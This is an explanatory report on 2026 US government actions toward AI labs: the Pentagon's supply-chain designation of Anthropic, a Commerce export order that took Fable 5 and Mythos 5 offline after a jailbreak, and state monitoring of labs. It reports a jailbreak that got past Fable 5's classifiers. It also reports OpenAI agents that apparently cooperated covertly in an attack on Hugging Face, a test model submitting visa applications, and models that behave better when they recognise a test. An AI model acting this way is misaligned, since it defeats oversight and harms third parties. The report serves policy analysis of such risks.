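Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. The fullest account, which the government did not dispute, is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply-chain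 risk or might use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this ban.

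OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement soon afterwards, with red lines on mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. These look much like the limits for which the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic, although Amodei called the accompanying safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo. The only way Duffy found for OpenAI to enforce the limits was to end the contract, and Anthropic had also thought it was free to leave.

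An OpenAI employee gave a more hopeful view in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. The agreement left OpenAI in charge of its own safeguards and, for the time being, excluded intelligence agencies such as the NSA. The employee also doubted that the ban on directing autonomous weapons limited the Pentagon much. Autonomous drones are useful mainly because they work when an enemy jams their communications, so they need a model on board, but OpenAI was supplying one through the cloud.

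The paperwork for Anthropic's designation came after the announcement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company, wrote a four-page memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

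### An existing product or a retrained one

By then the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat, as Lawfare reported. Whether the threat would have worked depends on what Hegseth meant to demand. Rozenshtein distinguishes an order to supply Claude without the contractual restrictions from an order to retrain Claude to remove its safeguards.

With the first kind of order, the government would argue that it wanted the same model with the same weights, on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set conditions. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favors the government on this question. Evidence from the later lawsuit strengthens the government's position a little more. The two restrictions existed only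 in the contract, so removing them would not have required changing the software. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

An order to retrain Claude looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point out that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But when the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it, partly because Congress had chosen not to grant that power. The FBI was relying on a weaker statute than the DPA, so the comparison is limited. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question that no court has settled, namely whether a company expresses its own views when it decides how its model should behave.

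In practice, a demand for new contract terms could lead to a demand for retraining. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's requests until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix. A contract that permits every lawful use does not remove refusals like these. If the Pentagon had won those terms and then found that Claude refused a task or did it badly, it would have needed Claude to be retrained, and its legal position for demanding that is weaker.

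### The government's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that the government, not its suppliers, should decide how the armed forces fight. Congress makes the law, and the president and the defence secretary answer for what the military does within it. A supplier that prohibits lawful uses adds a limit that no elected body has approved. The Pentagon also argues that a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to grant an exception. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it needed one.

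Joel Thayer defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses when the military depends on it, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do. This was a practical worry in late February. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools.

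The government's other argument rests on the fact that nobody can inspect a model's weights and see everything it will do. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In court, the government's lawyers concentrated on future versions, arguing that a company with strong moral objections to some uses could secretly train its next model to reflect those objections, whatever its contract allowed. They cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. They also argued that ending the Pentagon's direct purchases from Anthropic would not be enough, since Claude could still reach Pentagon systems through subcontractors.

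### Anthropic's case

Amodei agreed that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law was a weak protection against surveillance, because the law was written before AI could assemble scattered information about Americans on a large scale. If the Pentagon disagreed, it could buy from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to make the switch easy.

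Anthropic had a strong answer to the claim that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. A deployed model does not change, and the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon types into it. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing it. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude, but his second declaration, filed a week later, did not repeat the claim.

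The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss, because testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour. But the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version, and the same worry applies to all its AI suppliers. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case therefore depended on whether it could trust Anthropic, and its evidence for distrust was mostly that the company had argued with it, partly in public. Anthropic had also confirmed before the ban that it had no objection to the operation its executive had asked about.

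Anthropic also complained that the government was punishing it for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects, and that it had received no notice of the accusations or chance to answer them. The government's own conduct made the security argument look doubtful. Three days before Hegseth called the company a risk to national defence, he had proposed a DPA order that would have treated Claude as essential to it.

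### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic had to file two cases, both on 9 March, because challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the bans on 26 March. On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts but allowed other agencies to keep working with it, according to MeriTalk.

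The Justice Department also read the section 3252 designation quite narrowly in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, the department said that defence contractors could still use Claude for other customers. It said they could also use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

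Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair process. She read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

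Anthropic cited the 1952 steel case to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had not shown this. The finding matters for future presidents because the steel decision protects companies from a president who takes their property without authority, but does much less to protect them from one who tells his own agencies to stop buying. Lin also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

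On 25 September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on the 2018 act, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk the law covers. It also held that weighing the dangers of a new technology was the secretary's job and that he had broken neither the act nor the Constitution.

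The judges disagreed partly because of the statutes, since the 2018 act does not require an adversary. They also differed over how much proof to require. Lin wanted a specific reason to expect sabotage and found none, while Katsas and Rao gave much more weight to the secretary's judgement. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for taking the meanings of key terms from a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

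Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Samuel Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November.

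If the September ruling stands, a defence secretary will have a fairly easy way to punish a lab that refuses military terms. The threat will work best on companies that depend on defence work. Anthropic expected all the bans together to cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted it, but it kept its two restrictions. Much of the danger came from Hegseth's ban on defence contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government could not defend. Being excluded only from Pentagon systems would hurt a large lab far less.

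### What the Pentagon did not take

Nothing in the public record shows the government trying to take Anthropic's weights, staff or research. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude, but it did not ask for the power to retrain them, and it placed no official in the company. Anthropic kept developing models as it chose. In April it announced a new model, Mythos, and news outlets soon reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using it.

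The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about seizure. It shows that officials will threaten compulsion within months of a disagreement, and that a company can refuse and stay in business. No court had to decide whether the DPA covers an order to hand over weights, or whether a president could put someone in charge of a training run.

The case also shows how long the courts take. Lin's first order came 27 days after the ban, and her full ruling took six months. In 1952 the Supreme Court returned the steel mills to their owners eight weeks after the seizure, which was soon enough because the mills had changed little. Eight weeks could be far too long for a lab seized during the critical moment.

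## How an export order took two models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. The order relied on export law, which until then had affected AI mainly by limiting chip sales.

### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) highlights one of these, classifiers,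 which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

Officials already distrusted how Anthropic chose its partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The NSA was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

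Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day officials contacted Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to act. A letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

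The two sides disagree about the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that they acted reluctantly after he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that the first call was only a request to take Fable 5 down, with no details, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

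### What the jailbreak could do

Officials feared that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 users the abilities of the stronger Mythos 5. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the jailbreak but mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models. If the jailbreak worked as officials feared, anyone abroad with a Fable account could have used most of the abilities Anthropic was withholding.

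Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. A Chinese intelligence service would therefore not have needed Fable 5 for anything in Amazon's report.

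That comparison covers only what Amazon found, and officials may have had other reasons for alarm. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) reports a claim, relayed by Senator Mark Warner, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified test systems within hours. The journalist who passed it on warned against taking it literally. Even if accurate, the claim is about Mythos and doesn't show that Fable 5's safeguards had failed.

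### A private letter with the force of a rule

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which restricts exports according to who will use them and for what, lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

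The order did not fit its stated legal grounds well. Lutnick cited section 744.22, which covers military intelligence users from a set list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order applied to people of every foreign nationality. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed that act's interagency and public-notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

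### Is answering a prompt an export?

If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, export law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". It is unsettled whether a model's answer to a foreign national's prompt counts as such a release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it "a considerable stretch" to treat access to the model as an export. A user types a question and receives text, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government's argument is no easier to make for a user in London, because the model stays on its server and only the answer crosses the border.

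Commerce could reply that a model's answers can be used to copy it. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the replies, and Anthropic has often complained that Chinese labs do this to Claude. But the rules on ordinary software weaken this argument. They treat showing a foreigner source code, which programmers write and read, as a deemed export, but exclude object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

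Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government had a more plausible legal case here than in the Pentagon dispute, but that its strength depended on what the government meant to control. The case is strongest for the models' weights, which are the technology itself. Export law arguably also covers some of the models' answers, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include hacking tools. To ban all foreign use on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered such use.

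Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later. The 2018 act removes the usual route for challenging export decisions in court, so a lab that receives a similar letter in the future may have trouble getting a judge to review it.

### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. A payment card or an internet address may suggest where someone lives, but it does not establish citizenship. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties. With 200 million users, a check that wrongly let through one person in a thousand would have allowed 200,000 violations, so the only safe way to comply that evening was to cut off everyone's access.

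Lutnick may have wanted this result. FutureSearch cites a report that Amodei told him the order meant Anthropic could not offer the model at all, and that Lutnick answered, "that's the point." Export law gave him no direct power to stop Americans from using an American product at home, so a rule about foreigners may have been the quickest way to do it.

When the department relaxed the order on 26 June, it avoided the nationality problem by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Checking a customer against a list of organisations was much easier for Anthropic than checking millions of passports.

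### Foreign safety researchers

The original order also covered any Anthropic employee who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Without a licence, these employees could not legally use Mythos 5 until the 26 June letter exempted them, or Fable 5 until the controls ended on 30 June. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. For example, someone on a work visa who had built Fable 5's classifiers could not have tested a fix on Fable 5.

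Less than three weeks of this probably did little lasting damage, but the same rule could do much more harm during the critical moment. Suppose 30 people understand a new system well enough to test it, and 12 of them are foreign. The lab would lose two-fifths of its testers in an evening, perhaps including the only person who understood a particular warning sign. It could not easily turn to allied governments for help either. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, and its foreign staff would have needed a licence to continue.

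A court might not protect these researchers. If judges decided that answering a prompt is not an export, foreign customers would regain access, but foreign employees who work directly with the weights could still be receiving a deemed export. The restriction on these employees therefore has the best legal basis of any part of the order, and it is also the most likely to harm safety work. It would make it harder for a foreign spy on the staff, but not an American one, to copy the weights.

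Some foreign researchers might also leave. Kahn (2026) reported on the first night, in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, predicted the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. They would take their skills to the country the order was meant to hold back.

### What Anthropic gave in return

In the first week of talks, officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Security experts consider this impossible, and by 18 June the administration had accepted that no model can be completely jailbreak-proof. The two sides started work on a way to grade how serious a jailbreak is. Under Anthropic's draft, the grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack,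 and how easily others could find it.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed three promises by Anthropic. The company would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also offered designated officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, a large amount of computing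 power for government testing and research, and dedicated teams to work on priorities it shared with the government. Some of these commitments extended nearly two years of existing cooperation, so the order doesn't explain all of them.

### Was the order reasonable?

The best argument for the order is that a company can switch a model back on, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a hospital. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the export lawyer's case that if officials conclude a jailbreak could give foreigners a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the export and settle the technical argument afterwards. Anthropic had itself called models of this class too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able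 to block models that present unacceptable risks. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

This argument justifies a pause of a few days better than a pause of 18 days. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had already found that other public models could discover the same flaws, and government testers could have repeated that check quickly. According to Anthropic, Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department has not published an evaluation that explains why it needed to withdraw Fable 5.

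Critics thought the order was arbitrary, and some saw it as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. The government took no similar action against other public models that could do what Amazon had reported. Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, called it "simply cartoonish". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The shutdown had cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems.

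OpenAI was under pressure too. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. While Fable 5 was still offline, FutureSearch estimated a 52 per cent chance that the order was mainly about political leverage and a 30 per cent chance that officials were genuinely worried about foreign access. It also predicted that foreigners would probably not regain access in 2026, but they regained it within days. Fable 5's quick return makes it less likely that foreign use of that model was the main concern. Mythos 5 at first returned only to American organisations, as one would expect if officials were worried about the stronger model.

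The complaint about process is stronger because it does not depend on anyone's motives. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim and no remedy milder than a shutdown. He proposes a review agency that could require a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and impose temporary restrictions only for a dangerous capability with weak safeguards. The agency would have had 72 hours to determine whether the jailbreak was closer to Anthropic's description, which would have led to a patch, or to Sacks's, which would have led to restrictions.

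### How far this was from a seizure

A state can evidently act on a frontier lab quickly. About a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter, and less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown. The order affected allies as well as rivals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the European Union had been offered access to Mythos only days before the order. European politicians responded by calling for AI that Washington could not switch off, so the order may have encouraged other states to build their own frontier models.

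Civilian officials, not the armed forces, ran the operation. Lutnick signed the letters and Bessent spoke to Amodei, and Kessler testified that BIS does not need the Defense Department's approval for an "is informed" letter. But the NSA's reported lobbying suggests that a military agency may be able to get much of what it wants by persuading a civilian one.

Anthropic kept its weights and continued to decide what to train. No official took charge of a project or gained the right to give researchers orders, though the company promised staff and computing power for government priorities. The government mainly gained power over who could use the finished models. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved Mythos users at any time. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stayed out of the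 voluntary review system.

An export order would be much less useful against an intelligence explosion, because a lab does not need customers to cause one. Anthropic's American employees could have kept running both models internally throughout June. To stop or direct such work, a government would need to know what the lab was doing and have some power over its research, and the June order provided neither.

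## How states watch and steer AI companies without owning them

A government that plans to act at the critical moment needs to know beforehand what the labs are doing. The United States and China both collect information from AI companies and use it, along with contracts, tests and threats, to influence them. Chinese officials started with broad legal powers and a habit of supervision, while American officials built most of their system in 2026, and much of it is voluntary.

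### What a state can see

Computing power is the hardest thing for a lab to hide. Frontier training needs huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. President Biden's 2023 order, since rescinded, required companies to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and any cluster of chips able to do 10²⁰ a second. A cluster of that size would finish such a run in about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent. An official who knows the size of a cluster and the day a run started can therefore estimate when a new model will be ready.

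A lab can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one week and run automated AI researchers the next, so its use of them can't be determined from the chips alone. If a lab suddenly moved most of its chips from paying customers to its own research, that would be one of the better signs of an intelligence explosion, and the cloud company that owns the machines might see it before any official did. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. A phone call from Amazon, which rents computers to Anthropic, had already prompted the June export order.

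Changes in hiring and publishing can also reveal a project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A lab that stops publishing, or loses several alignment researchers in a month, might attract similar attention. Automation makes hiring harder to interpret, though, because a lab may stop recruiting just as AI takes over the research and progress speeds up.

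Test results are more direct evidence and can show how much AI research a model can do by itself, or whether it can break into a well-defended network. But if officials test a model only just before release, the company may already have been using it internally for months. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Incident reports show whether developers control what they have built. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how details of the agents' activity came out over the following weeks. Incident reports come only after the event, and only if the lab noticed it.

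A government would learn most about what a lab intends from the lab's private communications, such as a chief executive's warning to the board that the next model will do most of the company's research. Such communications are also the hardest information to obtain legally. To read an American manager's messages for intelligence purposes, US agencies generally need a judge to find probable cause that the manager is working for a foreign power. The wiretaps in *AI 2027* would need a justification of this kind.

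None of these signals identifies the critical moment on its own, and an official with only a pre-release test to go on would probably miss it. Seeing a lab cut off customers, stop hiring and report that its model could run experiments unaided would together give an official good reason to think the moment was close.

### One report, two uses

A state that monitors AI labs can use the same information for public safety or for military advantage. Suppose a lab reports that its new model has found an unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use. A safety official wants the manufacturer to fix the flaw quickly. An intelligence officer may want it left open, because a rival's army runs the same software.

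The US National Security Agency (NSA) both defends government networks and breaks into foreign ones. It used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 gave the NSA a role in receiving information from AI companies. According to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, the order told the agency to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the Treasury and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Participation is voluntary, and companies that join help find and fix software flaws. The stated purpose is defensive, but The Cairo Review cites reports from the same month that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model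 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. There is no public evidence that the agency has used the clearinghouse for attacks, or of a rule against doing so.

Reports of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) also have two uses. Safety officials can use them to fix the model's weaknesses, and military users can use them to get a model to do work it keeps refusing.

The overlap is sometimes good for safety, because the people who know most about attacking networks work for military and intelligence agencies. A civilian office that shut them out would be worse at judging how dangerous a model is. It matters who makes the decision when the two purposes conflict, and whether anyone outside the agencies can check it.

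### Voluntary tests before release

The June order also asked labs to let the government test their most capable models before release. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the final version allowed 30 days for this, down from 90 in an earlier version. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that national security agencies gained early access to models but no authority to approve or block a launch.

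*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department runs the reviews and had used them on leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. Several AI executives reportedly believe the government now expects early access whatever the order says. One reason to believe this is that Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic, promised to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that do not cooperate, in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls*. After losing two models for 18 days, a company would probably give up 30 days voluntarily.

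The White House has kept the framework for these reviews confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it and develop it openly. The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, since a lab could otherwise train its model to pass them. That does not explain why the public can't know which dangers the government tests for, who sees the results, or what happens when a model does badly.

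Besides testing AI models, governments use them. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An agency that uses a model every day learns what it can do, whether or not anyone calls this monitoring. It also comes to depend on the model, which gives it a reason to care who runs the company that makes it.

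### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's Super Intelligence Force brought these efforts under one group of officials in October. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who oversees all the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. The other members are Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that Congress has given the group no powers. It can therefore only coordinate agencies that already have their own.

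Clayton's position lets him compare what American labs report with what spies learn about Chinese ones, which no company could do. But intelligence agencies usually protect information, while safety often depends on telling other labs about a problem quickly.

The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists them as threats to computer networks and essential services, the misuse of biology and of technology with both civilian and military uses, and failures of "model control and accountability". The last is the closest to alignment.

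Michael must build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the group's first case, an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The four leaders warned every lab that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility."

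Michael is an awkward choice for this job. The Pentagon is a customer of the labs and Anthropic's opponent in court, and he has already threatened uncooperative companies. A lab may wonder whether reporting a serious jailbreak to him will bring help or another export order. In the 1970s, American pilots were similarly wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which could not punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976, and it removes the names before sharing what it learns. A similar reporting system for AI would probably collect more reports of near misses.

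There is still a case for Michael. His department already has secure networks, staff with clearances and long experience of foreign hackers, which a new civilian office might need years to acquire. The threat of punishment could also make labs report incidents they would rather hide. The threat works best on incidents that outsiders would discover anyway, such as a model breaking into another company. It works badly on the incidents that matter most near the critical moment, such as a model deceiving its developers in an internal test, because only the lab would know about them.

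The administration is divided over how much to supervise AI companies. Curi describes Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as working behind the scenes for some oversight, and Michael and David Sacks as opposing it, worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. The official building the reporting system is thus sceptical of regulation but quite ready to use compulsion. These positions are consistent if he wants to keep labs responsive to the government without binding the government to rules.

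### The company accord

The companies' main promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September. The companies are Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it calls for:

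1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

Because the accord's first layer covers training, it could catch a dangerous model that a lab never plans to release, which the 30-day reviews could easily miss. But the auditors report to the company's board, and the accord gives the government no right to see their findings.

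Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility. Kupor and other officials argue that securities law still gives audits and reports to boards legal force. If an auditor tells directors about a serious danger and they hide it from investors, the investors can sue. This gives the most protection at publicly traded companies, and Anthropic became one in November. It gives less at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay its listing. The protection is also limited because investors sue over lost money, and an accident that kills people elsewhere may cost them little until much later.

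The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met members of the task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

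Under these dates, auditors may start work a month before a company has standards to audit against. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no date for them to finish. The statement also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Officials had evidently examined those discoveries in some detail, and what they learned would be just as useful to a codebreaking agency.

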